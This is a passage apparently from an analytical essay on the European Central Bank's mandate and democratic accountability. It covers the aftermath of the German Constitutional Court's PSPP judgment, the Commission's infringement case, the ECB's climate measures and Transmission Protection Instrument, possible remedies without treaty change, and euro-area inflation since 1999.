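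The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) records that the finance ministry received the documents on 26 June 2020, forwarded them to the Bundestag and declared itself satisfied. Members of parliament could read the classified ones in the Bundestag's Secret Records Office. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The governing parties, the liberal FDP and the Greens supported the resolution, the far-right AfD voted against it and Die Linke abstained. Four members broke with their parties, complaining among other things that the documents were in English and partly secret. On 3 August, two days before the deadline, the Bundesbank wrote to one of the plaintiffs that it agreed with the government and parliament and would continue to buy bonds.

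### Two accounts of the same events

The ECB replied to the Bundesbank, never to the German court. The Bundesbank belongs to the Eurosystem and may ask its partners for permission to share documents. Lagarde did not mention the court, PSPP or proportionality in her three-sentence letter. Mersch said on 2 July that the ECB was subject only to the Court of Justice and that the disclosure was consistent with this. Because the Governing Council constantly evaluated side effects, he could present the June discussion as normal work.

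The German authorities presented the same discussion as the remedy the court had ordered. The court had asked for a new decision by the Governing Council, and the authorities pointed to the two decisions about continuing the older purchases. As the German court quotes them, these decisions specify how much the ECB would buy and for how long, but they don't cover proportionality, and the reasoning about it appears only in the account of the discussion.

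A strict judge could have objected to this. Astrid Wallrabenstein, who joined Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that summer, had said in an interview that the "technical form" was perhaps less important than better transparency. In an order of 12 January 2021, the court quoted the interview and excluded her from the enforcement case over possible bias (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021).

The ECB's critics noticed a weakness in the compromise. The court had ordered the German government to press the ECB for an explanation, but the government had already argued before the court that PSPP was proportionate, so it had little reason to find the explanation inadequate. And although the judgment protected voters' rights, voters could read only the published part of the evidence.

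### The order of April 2021

In August 2020 some of the successful plaintiffs asked the German court to enforce its judgment. A group of more than 1,700 wanted to see the confidential documents. Another plaintiff wanted the Bundesbank to stop buying bonds and sell those it held.

On 29 April 2021 seven judges dismissed both applications for enforcement orders as inadmissible. An enforcement order can only give effect to a judgment as it stands, but the plaintiffs were challenging steps the authorities took afterwards. Reviewing those steps would have required a new case, which the plaintiffs were free to bring. The court makes an exception if the authorities do nothing, or so little that it amounts to nothing.

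The judges found that the exception did not apply. They listed committee meetings, a public hearing, debates and the Bundestag's resolution, and held that the government and parliament had broad discretion over how to respond. They acknowledged that no detailed records existed of how the government had approached the ECB. The ministry's letter approving the documents came only two days after the ECB had agreed to release them, but the judges found it plausible that several weeks of review had preceded the letter. They expressly left open whether the ECB's assessment met the legal requirements "in every respect".

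In 2020 the German Constitutional Court had criticised the Court of Justice for looking only for manifest errors. In its later order, the German court asked only whether the German response was so inadequate that it amounted to inaction. There is a legal reason for the difference, because the duty to act on a judgment leaves politicians a choice of means. But as a result, no court ever examined the quality of the balancing that the German judges had demanded. Hilpold, in *So Long Solange*, sees the order as a return to a more conciliatory tone. The order also spared the Bundesbank a choice between EU law and German law.

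### The Commission's case against Germany

The practical dispute was already over when the Commission opened infringement proceedings on 9 June 2021. In such proceedings, the Commission first sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and can then sue the member state in the Court of Justice. According to a note by the Bundestag's research staff, the Commission accused Germany of violating the primacy and uniform application of EU law. It also objected that the German judges had rejected *Weiss* without first sending the Court of Justice another question. DW's *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany* reports that the Commission called the judgment "a serious precedent" for the highest courts of other member states.

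The lawyer Thu Nguyen defended the Commission's decision to act against Germany in Verfassungsblog's *A Matter of Principle* (2021), although she saw good reasons to do nothing. The bond purchases were continuing, a government cannot order independent courts to change their rulings, and the German judges were unlikely to give way to another judgment from the EU Court of Justice. But the Commission was also challenging Poland over the primacy of EU law, and sparing Germany would have supported Polish and Hungarian complaints about double standards. In a comment on the article, Jacques Ziller noted that the Commission had previously won infringement cases over judgments of the highest courts in Italy and France.

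A trial would have been awkward for the Court of Justice, which would have had to judge a refusal to follow its own ruling. Andreas Voßkuhle, the German court's president at the time of the 2020 judgment, said nobody could be more biased than the Court of Justice in such a case.

Germany replied on 3 August 2021. The Reuters journalists Kraemer, Siebelt and Chambers, whose agency saw the letter, reported that the government called the case unfounded and maintained that its courts had acted in accordance with EU law. It also proposed a dialogue between the Court of Justice and national constitutional courts. The Commission closed the case on 2 December and gave its reasons in the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021). It relied on three commitments:

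- Germany affirmed the autonomy, primacy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law.
- Germany recognised the decisions of the Court of Justice as final and binding. It also accepted that only that court, and not German courts hearing constitutional complaints, could review the legality of EU acts.
- The government would use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid another ultra vires finding.

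The government had sent its reply to the Bundestag, but the public could not read it when the case closed. Wachowiec requested both sides' letters that day for a Polish organisation (*Letter of formal notice and response*, 2021), and the Commission granted the request early in 2022.

### Can a government make such promises?

The first commitment is qualified. A week after replying to the Commission, the government said in answer to questions from FDP members of the Bundestag that it was bound by the German Constitutional Court's decisions (Bundesregierung, *Vertragsverletzungsverfahren aufgrund des PSPP-Urteils des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2021). It also quoted the court's view that EU law takes precedence only within the limits of the German constitution's authorisation. Germany can affirm primacy as a general principle and still keep this reservation, because the two conflict only in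 rare cases such as PSPP.

Germany also conceded little in its commitment on constitutional complaints. As the Bundestag's researchers point out, German case law already barred complaints aimed directly at EU acts. The commitment, as the Commission summarizes it, does not rule out the kind of complaint that succeeded in 2020, which challenged the German authorities' failure to act.

The promise to avoid another ultra vires finding was the most controversial. Georg Eisenreich, Bavaria's justice minister, welcomed the end of the case but insisted that no government may influence what a court decides. He called on the federal government to publish its reply and rule out any such influence (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Presseerklärung der EU-Kommission wirft Fragen auf*, 2021). In *All's well that ends well*, the law professor Giegerich (2021) read the reported commitments as a complete disavowal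 of the 2020 judgment, but agreed that the government had limited means of restraining the court.

A government can promise to defend an EU measure in court, urge the judges to send the Court of Justice a second question, ask the ECB to explain itself before a judgment rather than afterwards, and encourage it to attend the next hearing. It cannot promise that the judges will be persuaded, and it must obey them if they are not. New legislation might not help either. The FDP members cited a legal opinion that not even a constitutional amendment could establish the unconditional primacy of EU law, because the German court derives its limits on that primacy from the unamendable core of the constitution. The government's answer did not address this point directly.

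The Commission therefore obtained a public statement of principle and a promise of good conduct, but no guarantee. Winning in court might not have brought much more. The Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2020) had warned that Germany might find it impossible to comply with such a ruling because its courts are independent. The case did not affect the bond purchases either. Lagarde wrote in September 2021 that the Bundesbank's participation in PSPP did not depend on the case.

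### More talk of proportionality

The ECB's language changed quickly. OMFIF counted four references to proportionality in the accounts of 42 monetary policy meetings from 2015 onwards, and nine in the accounts of the next three meetings. The strategy the ECB adopted in July 2021 made proportionality and side effects part of its regular assessment. In 2022 the ECB created the Transmission Protection Instrument, under which it can buy the bonds of countries whose borrowing costs rise without economic justification. The Governing Council must judge these purchases proportionate before it starts them.

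It is harder to tell whether the ECB also reasons differently. The June 2020 account mentions many of the burdens that the German judges had listed. But its overall conclusion is general enough to fit almost any programme a central bank wants to continue, and it does not explain how the members weighed those burdens or what result would have led them to buy fewer assets.

Feld and Wieland proposed a more demanding method. The ECB would use simple rules to calculate benchmarks for its interest rate and the size of its bond holdings. If it chose a lower rate or bought more bonds than the benchmarks suggested, it would have to explain why the expected effect on inflation justified the additional risks. They believed this would strengthen the bank's independence in practice. The benchmarks could be disputed, since different rules produce different results, but outsiders could see when the ECB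 departed from them and judge its explanation. The ECB has not bound itself to such benchmarks.

The judgment also did not make the bond holdings much more transparent. In 2021 the FDP members asked whether the Eurosystem's holdings of some bonds exceeded PSPP's original limit of 33%, or even 50%, as a newspaper had reported. The government replied that the Eurosystem did not publish its holdings of individual bonds because it did not want investors to anticipate its purchases. The Bundesbank could not reproduce the newspaper's figures but gave an assurance that the purchases were lawful.

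### Later complaints in Germany

PEPP looked more vulnerable in court than PSPP had been, because the ECB relaxed the two rules that had saved PSPP from a finding of monetary financing. It did not apply the 33% limit to PEPP, and it allowed itself to depart from the capital shares while the programme was running. By July 2020 the AfD had announced it would go to court.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on PEPP only in November 2026, long after the ECB had stopped buying bonds under the programme. It dismissed both a constitutional complaint and an application in a dispute between constitutional bodies (Bentzien, 2026, *BVerfG verwirft Verfahren gegen PEPP-Programm der EZB*). According to the court's *Inadmissible challenges to the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP)* (2026), anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must engage with the arguments on both sides. If the government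 and the Bundestag have seriously examined the measure and consider it lawful, the complaint must address their reasoning. These complaints had not done so sufficiently.

The court did not rule that PEPP was lawful. It kept its power to review EU acts but made that power harder for plaintiffs to invoke. Plaintiffs must now answer the defence of a measure offered by the government and the Bundestag, which creates some tension because they usually accuse those same bodies of failing to control the EU. The requirement is still reasonable, because plaintiffs must respond to the official view but need not accept it, and the government and the Bundestag have a reason to examine a programme before anyone sues.

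The court was also cautious in December 2022, when it rejected two complaints about the EU's pandemic recovery fund, for which the Commission could borrow up to €750 billion (Federal Constitutional Court, *Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision*, 2022). PSPP remains the only EU programme that the court has declared ultra vires.

### The judgment abroad

Other national courts had defied the Court of Justice before. The Czech Constitutional Court declared a Court of Justice ruling on pensions ultra vires in 2012, and Denmark's Supreme Court refused to follow another ruling in 2016. Nguyen noted in Verfassungsblog that the German court carries far more political weight in the EU, which raised fears that its defiance would inspire others. But other courts did not simply copy it. In April 2021 the French government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to find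 that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a ruling on data retention, and the court refused to review the question.

The main worry was Poland, whose prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, had praised the German judgment as one of the most important in the EU's history. In March 2021 he asked the Polish Constitutional Tribunal to examine the primacy of EU law. On 7 October the Tribunal held that several provisions of the Treaty on European Union, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. Morawiecki defended the ruling in the European Parliament by citing the constitutional courts of other countries, including Germany.

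Both courts said the EU had exceeded the powers its members had given it, and claimed the right to decide this themselves. Their cases otherwise had little in common.

| | German Constitutional Court, 2020 | Polish Constitutional Tribunal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who brought the case | Private plaintiffs, against their own government and parliament | The prime minister |
| What the judges rejected | One bond-buying programme and part of one ruling | Treaty provisions as the Court of Justice interpreted them |
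| Subject | The reasons for an ECB decision | EU control over the independence of Polish judges |
| Earlier question to the Court of Justice | Yes | No |
| Way out | A better explanation from the ECB | A change to the constitution or the treaties, or leaving the EU |

The German judgment gave the Polish government a respectable example to cite, and the government's critics had to explain why the comparison was misleading. But it probably did not cause the Polish judgment. The government had been fighting the EU over its judicial reforms for years, and the Tribunal included judges whose appointments were unlawful.

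The Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice over rulings by the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, and won in December 2025. The Court held that the Tribunal had violated the primacy and uniform application of EU law, and that a national court may not decide on its own where the EU's powers end. It also found that the Tribunal was not an independent court established by law, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three judges and its president.

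The finding about appointments does not affect the German court, whose independence nobody in the dispute questioned. The ruling on who decides where the EU's powers end applies to the German court as much as to the Polish Tribunal, but the German court has not accepted it. Its PEPP order of November 2026 set out what plaintiffs must show before it will consider declaring an EU act ultra vires, so it still claims the power to make that declaration.

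## Who decides when the mandate gives no answer?

Even if the two courts agreed on who may review the ECB, they would find no answer in the treaties to many of the questions the bank now faces. De Boer and van 't Klooster use the term "authorisation gap" for cases where the ECB has to make a choice with far-reaching consequences and its mandate gives almost no guidance. The bank can often cite the treaties to defend either acting or not acting, and in both cases no elected body has made the decision.

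### How the gaps arise

Some gaps in the mandate date from 1990, when the central bankers who drafted the Statute described the ECB's instruments in general terms so that it could adapt as financial markets changed. The Bundesbank's law, by contrast, had specified which assets it could trade, including their maturities and guarantors. De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that few people noticed the difference as long as almost everyone held the monetarist view of the ECB's task.

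After 2008 the bank met problems that the drafters had left open or had not expected.

| Problem | What the ECB did | What it could also have defended |
|---|---|---|
| Investors panic about a government's bonds | Bought the bonds, or offered to | Leaving the price to investors |
| Interest rates near zero do not raise inflation enough | Bought bonds on a large scale | Accepting lower inflation |
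| Corporate bond purchases affect the climate | At first, bought in proportion to the market | Favouring companies with lower emissions |

Central bankers disagreed about these choices too. Jens Weidmann thought the ECB should disregard low inflation caused by cheap oil, because the lower oil price was saving consumers and firms billions. In 2019 Klaas Knot, the president of the Dutch central bank, found low inflation worrying but did not think new bond purchases were the right response. Neither was asking the ECB to depart from its mandate.

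New goals, like new tools, create gaps in the mandate. A central bank that knows its asset purchases affect carbon emissions is making a choice even if it ignores the effect.

### Why judges cannot close them

A permissive court accepts the ECB's choice and a strict one substitutes its own judgement, but neither makes the choice more democratic.

De Boer and van 't Klooster give the stricter German court some credit for recognising this problem and for making the ECB explain the side effects of its policy. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether the bank struck the right balance. They are experts in interpreting the law, which helps little where the law gives no answer, and in a trial they hear from the parties and a few chosen experts rather than everyone the policy affects. A national court is even worse placed, because most of those people live in other countries.

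A defender of the ECB could reply that a broad mandate is itself an authorisation, since the drafters left the choice of instruments open on purpose. This is a good argument about instruments, but it is less convincing about who should benefit from them, because a parliament that lets a bank choose its instruments has not decided which industries should get cheaper credit. Judicial review is still useful despite the argument about courts, since judges can enforce the limits that the treaties do contain.

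### Corporate bonds and the secondary objective

Climate policy is a good test because the treaties mention the environment. The ECB's secondary objective refers to the EU's aims in Article 3 TEU. These include balanced growth, full employment, social progress and environmental protection, and the article does not rank them. Feld and Wieland conclude that the ECB has substantial freedom to decide which of these aims to pursue and how much weight to give them. The Bank of England has less freedom, because its law singles out growth and employment and the Treasury must set out the government's economic policy at least once a year.

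When the ECB began buying corporate bonds, it followed a principle of "market neutrality" and bought in proportion to the bonds available. If utilities, car makers and oil companies account for 20% of the economy but have issued 40% of its corporate bonds, a neutral buyer spends €40 billion of every €100 billion on their bonds, and their borrowing costs fall more than other companies' do. De Boer and van 't Klooster report that the ECB's purchases favoured carbon-intensive firms, which rely more on bonds. The policy had a thin legal basis in the treaty requirement that the bank respect "the principle of an open market economy". Çınar adds that the programme encouraged companies to buy back their own shares instead of investing, which enriched shareholders. The ECB was therefore already affecting who gained before it had any climate policy.

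In its 2021 strategy review, the bank committed to taking climate change into account. On 4 July 2022 the ECB (2022) announced that it would do so in its corporate bond purchases, collateral rules, disclosure requirements and risk management. It would tilt its bond holdings towards companies with better climate performance. The longer text in CDE Almería's *ECB takes further steps to incorporate climate change into its monetary policy* gives two reasons: the financial risk to the Eurosystem and, "with reference to our secondary objective", support for the green transition. Gulf Times' *ECB to adjust corporate bond holdings* reported that the total amount of purchases would still depend "solely" on monetary policy.

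The tilting lasted from October 2022 until the purchases finished at the end of 2024, according to Banka Slovenije's *Climate aspects of monetary policy implementation*. ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio* reports that the portfolio's carbon intensity fell by 38% between 2021 and 2024, though companies' own emission cuts may explain part of this. The ECB then set a target of cutting carbon intensity by a further 7% a year on average. In June 2026 it acknowledged that it could no longer tilt its reinvestments, because it was letting the portfolio run down.

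In June 2020, before the tilting began, the German Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint against the corporate bond programme. But it indicated that such a programme might count as economic policy if it amounted to state aid or substantially distorted competition. Tilting comes closer to meeting those conditions than proportional buying does, because its purpose is to treat companies differently.

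### The climate factor

After the purchases ended, the ECB shifted its climate policy to collateral. In July 2025 it announced a "climate factor", which lowers the value it assigns to a company's bonds when a bank pledges them for a loan (ECB, 2025). The reduction is larger for bonds that could lose more value from, for example, a sudden change in climate policy or technology. The factor took effect on 15 June 2026. In July 2026 the ECB decided to extend it to banks' loans to companies, no earlier than the end of 2027 (ECB, 2026).

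The extension matters because corporate loans make up 29% of the collateral that banks pledge, while corporate bonds make up less than 2%, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). But the effect on each loan is modest. The factor can reduce the final collateral value by at most 5%, depending on the borrower's sector, its own exposure to the transition and the time left until repayment. A loan that would otherwise count as €70 million of collateral will count as at least €66.5 million. The amount the bank can borrow against it therefore falls by at most €3.5 million, and the bank may charge the company slightly more.

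Critics object that unelected officials are choosing industrial policy. A factor that depends on a borrower's sector makes some industries' debt less useful to banks than others', and the public cannot check the result for a particular loan because the ECB will not publish it. But a lender has to value its collateral, and if an oil company's debt could lose value suddenly, ignoring that risk would favour the company and leave the Eurosystem exposed to the loss. A cap of 5% also looks more like a precaution than an attempt to redirect investment. The ECB does not exclude any company because of its emissions, whereas the Bank of England announced in June 2026 that it would refuse bonds from companies active in coal mining.

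The objection would become much stronger if the ECB did what some campaigners want. Positive Money has urged it to use collateral rules to align the banking system with the EU's environmental objectives, because the rules can shape which industries get cheap finance. An expert at the campaign group Reclaim Finance has criticised the ECB for not excluding the most polluting assets. Collateral rules could serve either risk management or environmental policy, and the Governing Council decides where risk management ends.

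The bank has also narrowed its justification. In 2022 it cited both risk and its secondary objective, but its announcements of the climate factor cite only risk. Serrano Rodriguez of the London School of Economics likewise describes the measure as serving risk-management goals. As Högenauer and Mendes (2025) explain in *The ECB's Evolving Mandate and High Independence*, lawyers generally hold that the ECB needs to coordinate with political institutions only when it acts under its secondary objective. If it can present a climate measure as part of its primary task, it owes those institutions less explanation, even if the effect on companies is the same.

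### The Transmission Protection Instrument

The bank has more discretion in the government bond market. On 21 July 2022 the Governing Council raised interest rates by half a percentage point, which might have led investors to demand much higher yields from Italy than from Germany. The same day, the Council created the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI). Çınar noted in August 2026 that the bank had not used it.

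Under the ECB's *The Transmission Protection Instrument* (2022), purchases to counter an unjustified rise in a country's borrowing costs would focus on public bonds with one to ten years left to run, with no limit set in advance. The Governing Council considers four criteria:

- **EU budget rules.** The country is not in an excessive deficit procedure, the EU's process for correcting large deficits, or the EU has not found that it failed to take effective action.
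- **Economic imbalances.** The country is not in the corresponding procedure for severe imbalances, or has not failed to take the recommended corrective action.
- **Public debt.** The debt is on a sustainable path. The council considers analyses by the Commission, the IMF and others alongside the ECB's own.
- **Economic policy.** The country keeps the commitments it made to obtain money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and follows the Commission's budget recommendations.

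The criteria, which the council can adjust as circumstances change, are only "an input" into the decision. The council must also examine market indicators and judge that the purchases are proportionate. Christine Lagarde told reporters that the council would have "the entire discretion", according to notes in investingLive's *Lagarde Q&A* (2022).

Suppose a new government announces a larger deficit and the yield on its bonds rises from 3% to 5%. The country is not in any EU procedure. The council has to decide how much of the increase reflects the government's plans and how much is panic. It has a case for buying the bonds if it attributes half a point to the plans, but must refuse if it attributes nearly all of the increase to them. Investors who learn of a refusal may sell more. The council must make the same judgement about when to stop buying, since it ends purchases either when transmission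 has durably improved or when it concludes that the country's own fundamentals are causing the high yields. Both decisions require central bankers to assess an elected government's economic policy, and their assessment affects what that government can afford.

OMT left part of this judgement to politicians, because a country first had to agree on a rescue programme with the other euro countries. De Boer and van 't Klooster considered that an improvement on the earlier bond purchases, for which the ECB had set its own informal conditions. TPI has no such requirement, so the ECB can act faster, but without a decision by finance ministers who answer to their parliaments.

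The criteria give political institutions some indirect influence. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Transmission Protection Instrument* points out that relying on the EU's economic rules increases the pressure the Commission and the Council can put on governments to comply, because a country that defies them also risks losing the ECB's support. But this influence lasts only while the ECB's Governing Council follows the criteria, and it has reserved the right not to. OMFIF's *10 years after Draghi moment, 'whatever it takes' becomes 'what if?'* (2022) describes the instrument as a device of mutual constraint and sees signs in its details that the Governing Council members favouring tighter policy had prevailed. That may have made the instrument less likely to be used, but a compromise among central bankers does not amount to democratic control.

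### Does price stability settle the choice?

The ECB replies that these decisions follow from its primary task. It argues that it cannot keep prices stable across the euro area if a rise in its key rate has mild effects in one country and causes a panic in another, and that it cannot lend safely against collateral if it ignores the risks. In a letter to the Parliament's economic committee, Lagarde also wrote that the bank was not acting "in a vacuum" on climate change but alongside policies decided by others (ECB, 2022).

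This is a sound explanation of why the ECB may act, but it does not determine how much of a rise in Italian yields is unjustified or how severely to mark down a steelmaker's debt. Högenauer and Mendes argue that the Court of Justice has made this explanation too easy to give, because it treats any measure meant to preserve monetary transmission as part of the primary mandate. Otmar Issing, whom they cite, wondered where such reasoning would end. If climate change matters because it affects prices, should the ECB also raise interest rates to offset the inflation that a carbon tax causes?

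Following the politicians' general direction doesn't fully settle the question either, because the ECB would still have to decide for itself when that direction had changed. Högenauer and Mendes observe that the ECB's choices have mostly matched the political mood, but that enthusiasm for green policies was fading after the European elections of 2024.

The opposite worry is that clearer guidance would give politicians control over monetary policy. Feld and Wieland cite economists who fear that governments will want to use a central bank's large bond holdings to help favoured industries or to pay for things that parliaments should finance. They also quote Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, who warned in 2010 that undue influence over bond purchases could let a government demand that the central bank finance its debt. If a majority can make the climate the central bank's first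 priority, it could later choose cheap loans to governments instead.

De Boer and van 't Klooster reply that independence should protect the bank's daily operations, not its choice of aims. They add that a short-sighted majority is less likely in the EU than in a single state, because member countries hold elections at different times and many actors can block a decision. They also consider decisions about the economy's long-term direction less vulnerable to electoral pressure than decisions about interest rates. This is persuasive for climate policy but much less so for TPI, where an indebted government may want help before its next election and so has an interest in lenient criteria. Because many actors can block a decision, bad guidance would be rare, but any guidance would be hard to agree on and slow to correct.

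### Remedies that need no treaty change

Political institutions could give the ECB more guidance, or scrutinise it better, under the present treaties. Some proposals for doing this come closer than others to the interference that Article 130 forbids.

| Remedy | Who would act | Does Article 130 allow it? | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the secondary objectives | The Council in its economic guidelines, or the Parliament in a resolution | Probably, if it sets general priorities and does not prescribe operations | Choices the ECB makes under price stability |
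| Formal agreement | The ECB with the Parliament, and possibly the Council and Commission | Yes, if the bank promises only to consult and explain | Nobody could overrule the bank |
| Regular proportionality assessments | The Governing Council | Yes, if the bank keeps control of the decision | The bank would still do the weighing |
| Expert support | The Parliament, from its own budget | Yes | Better questions, but no new powers |
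| Legislation on bond purchases | The Council, in some cases with the Parliament | Uncertain if it obstructs monetary policy | Individual decisions in a crisis |

Ranking the secondary objectives would address the climate gap most directly. The Council already adopts broad guidelines for economic policy under Article 121(2), and De Boer and van 't Klooster suggest that it use them to explain what it expects the secondary objective to achieve. There is a good legal argument for this, because the ECB cannot support the Union's general economic policies unless somebody else decides what they are. Putting emissions cuts ahead of expanding output would be a policy of that kind, whereas telling the ECB to buy fewer oil bonds would be an instruction.

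The Parliament could state its own ranking in its annual resolution, but only the Council adopts the guidelines, and the two might disagree. A ranking would also do little to constrain a measure like the climate factor, which the ECB justifies on grounds of risk. It could still help the bank, since De Boer and van 't Klooster think climate measures will continue to attract lawsuits without formal backing.

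Under a formal agreement, the political institutions could rank their priorities once a year, and the ECB would explain in writing how it had taken them into account or why price stability had prevented this. The letters that the ECB and the Parliament exchanged in 2023 are a precedent for putting procedures in writing, though they cover only existing practice. The agreement could only oblige the ECB to respond, because a promise to follow the priorities would be unlawful. Högenauer and Mendes doubt that such voluntary steps can replace treaty change, because the Court has confirmed the ECB's wider powers while the bank's greater openness depends largely on its own goodwill.

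The ECB can assess the proportionality of its measures without anyone's permission. Feld and Wieland reject the fear that such assessments would weaken the priority of price stability, and argue that the ECB has long made them under other names. In 2003 it clarified that it was aiming for inflation close to 2%, after weighing the benefits of lower inflation against the risk of deflation and other costs, and published a thick volume of studies to support the decision. It also aims to reach its target over the "medium term", which allows it to avoid raising rates so sharply that output collapses. A regular assessment could include the alternatives the bank rejected when it chose TPI or the climate factor. But de Boer and van 't Klooster insist that explaining a decision better does not make it democratic.

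Such assessments would be more useful if the Parliament had economists able to test them. In the 2025 issue of *Politics and Governance* edited by Högenauer and Mendes, Amie Kreppel and Caterina Tomasi found that members increasingly ask why the ECB made a decision and what effects it had. Independent staff could, for instance, estimate how much of a country's borrowing costs is justified, and members could ask the ECB's president to explain any difference from the bank's own estimate. The staff would still depend on the ECB for confidential data.

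Legislation is the only remedy here that could bind the bank. Article 125(2) allows the Council, after consulting the Parliament, to define the terms of the ban on monetary financing, as it did in a 1993 regulation. De Boer and van 't Klooster propose that the Council specify which purchases and conditions are compatible with the ban. The Parliament and the Council could also amend Article 18 of the Statute to define when the ECB may start a purchase programme. A law that obstructed the bank's monetary tasks could still infringe its independence.

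Clear criteria in legislation would narrow the TPI gap more than a ranking or a published assessment could. But the criteria would have to leave room for judgement in a panic, and governments that might need the support would be voting on them. Çınar would consider all these changes incomplete, because they concern only the relationship between public bodies. He argues that democratic reform of money must also deal with the power of the financial sector. Under the climate factor, for example, banks still decide which companies to lend to and which loans to pledge as collateral.

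Elected politicians have shown little interest in using the powers they have. Angela Merkel supported OMT and Emmanuel Macron supported PEPP, both informally. De Boer and van 't Klooster do not regard such approval as democratic consent, because no open debate precedes it and voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a clear decision. This can suit a government, which benefits if the ECB's programme works and can blame the bank if it fails.

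## Do results and public trust make up for weak democratic control?

When elected politicians give the ECB little guidance, its defenders have to rely on how well it performs. Jean-Claude Trichet did so in September 2011, when a journalist asked about German discontent with the bank. He replied that it had kept German inflation at about 1.55% a year for almost 13 years, better than Germany had managed over any period of that length in the previous half-century, and that he would like to hear some congratulations. He was arguing from output legitimacy, the idea that the ECB earns its authority by delivering the stable prices that governments promised at Maastricht.

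### Inflation since 1999

| Period | Euro-area inflation | The ECB's aim at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2008 | 2.2% a year on average | Below 2%, and from 2003 below but close to 2% |
| 2010 to 2019 | 1.3% a year on average, and about 1% from 2013 | Below but close to 2% |
| 2021 to 2023 | Below 1% in January 2021, 10.6% in October 2022, 2.9% in December 2023 | 2% from July 2021 |
| 2025 to November 2026 | 2.1% on average in 2025, 4.0% in October 2026, 3.7% in November | 2% |

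From 1999 to 2025 euro area inflation averaged about 2.1%, compared with nearly 3% in Germany under the mark. But that average combines seven years of inflation well below the ECB's aim with a surge far above it, and for the people who lived through both, one did not make up for the other. Consumer prices rose by about 17% between 2020 and 2023, when inflation of 2% a year would have raised them by 6%. Inflation returned to about 2% in 2025, but prices did not fall back.

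The latest rise in inflation began with the war in the Middle East. Inflation was 1.7% in January 2026, according to Eurostat's *Euro area annual inflation down to 1.7%* (2026). The partial closure of the Strait of Hormuz then drove up oil and gas prices. In the year to October, energy prices rose 21% and overall inflation was 4.0%, according to Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026). Energy makes up 9% of what households buy, so it accounted for 1.9 of the 4.0 percentage points. Without energy, inflation was 2.3%.

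Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) quotes Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, warning that companies might still pass on costs they had so far absorbed. The Irish Times' *Euro zone inflation eases but December rate hike still likely* (2026) reports that investors should still expect the ECB to raise rates.

### How much of the surge was the ECB's doing?

A central bank can't control the supply of gas, so it is unfair to blame it every time inflation misses the target. In the ECB working paper *Pandemic-era inflation dynamics in the euro area*, Barauskaitė Griškevičienė, Brand and Nguyen tried to separate the causes of the inflation surge that peaked in October 2022. They fitted a statistical model to data on prices, growth, interest rates, government spending and other variables from 2007 to mid-2024. To tell the causes apart, they assumed that each would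 leave a different pattern in the data. For instance, an energy shortage would raise energy prices and lower output, whereas strong demand would raise both.

Inflation rose by about eight percentage points between June 2021 and its peak. The economists attribute 2.4 points, or 30% of the rise, to disruptions in energy supply. Monetary policy added 0.9 points and government spending 0.6, together just under a fifth of the rise. Other demand, as economies reopened after the pandemic, and shortages of goods other than energy added about three points.

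Other researchers disagree about these shares. Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri attribute more than half of the rise in inflation to demand, most of it unrelated to policy. Marta Bańbura and colleagues emphasise supply and find that monetary policy contributed little or even lowered inflation, though Barauskaitė Griškevičienė and colleagues suspect that this model does not fully capture bond purchases. None of the three studies finds that the ECB was the main cause.

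The ECB did, however, start raising rates later than the American and British central banks. In the working paper's simulation, raising them six months earlier would have reduced peak inflation from about 10% to 8.5%, but average annual growth would have been 3.6 points lower. This makes the delay look sensible, although the paper is an ECB publication, not an independent assessment, and the size of the loss depends on the model. The simulation also shows how much discretion the bank had, because its mandate does not settle whether 1.5 points less inflation was worth a much weaker recovery.

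The same estimates suggest that the bank deserves only limited credit for the recovery from the surge. Inflation had fallen by more than seven percentage points by December 2023, with tighter monetary policy accounting for about one point and better energy supplies for about two. If outside events excuse the bank for most of its bad years, they must also explain part of its success in good years, including the calm first decade that Trichet was so proud of.

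### Does independence lower inflation?

Researchers usually compare central banks' independence by scoring their laws. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a still widely used index that combines 16 legal features into a score from 0 to 1. These features cover how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who makes monetary policy, whether price stability is the bank's main goal, and how freely the bank may lend to the government. The ECB scores highly on such measures, and Högenauer and Mendes call it the most independent central bank.

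Cukierman and his colleagues found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where practice often differed from the law. In *More effective than we thought* (2020), however, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez examined 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. The association was stronger in more democratic countries but also held in less democratic ones.

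This association does not prove that independence was the cause. Governments often reform their central banks at the same time as they cut deficits or open their markets, and inflation fell in most of the world in the 1990s. Legal independence is also a poor guide to how politicians behave. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Carola Binder, 2021) uses analysts' reports on individual countries and finds that about a tenth of central banks came under pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Pressure was associated with higher inflation, which supports the case for independence in practice, but some of the banks under pressure had strong legal protection, which weakens the case for relying on legal texts.

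Inflation in Europe has varied widely under similar legal protections for central banks. The ECB's legal independence has hardly changed since 1999, while euro-area inflation has ranged from below zero to above 10%. Article 130 also applies to the central banks of Sweden and Romania, yet Eurostat recorded inflation of 0.6% in Sweden and 7.0% in Romania in October 2026.

Cukierman's index also doesn't measure how hard a law is to change. A central bank can get the same score whether its statute is protected by a treaty or parliament could easily rewrite it, so studies that use the index cannot test whether treaty protection matters.

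### Trust in the ECB

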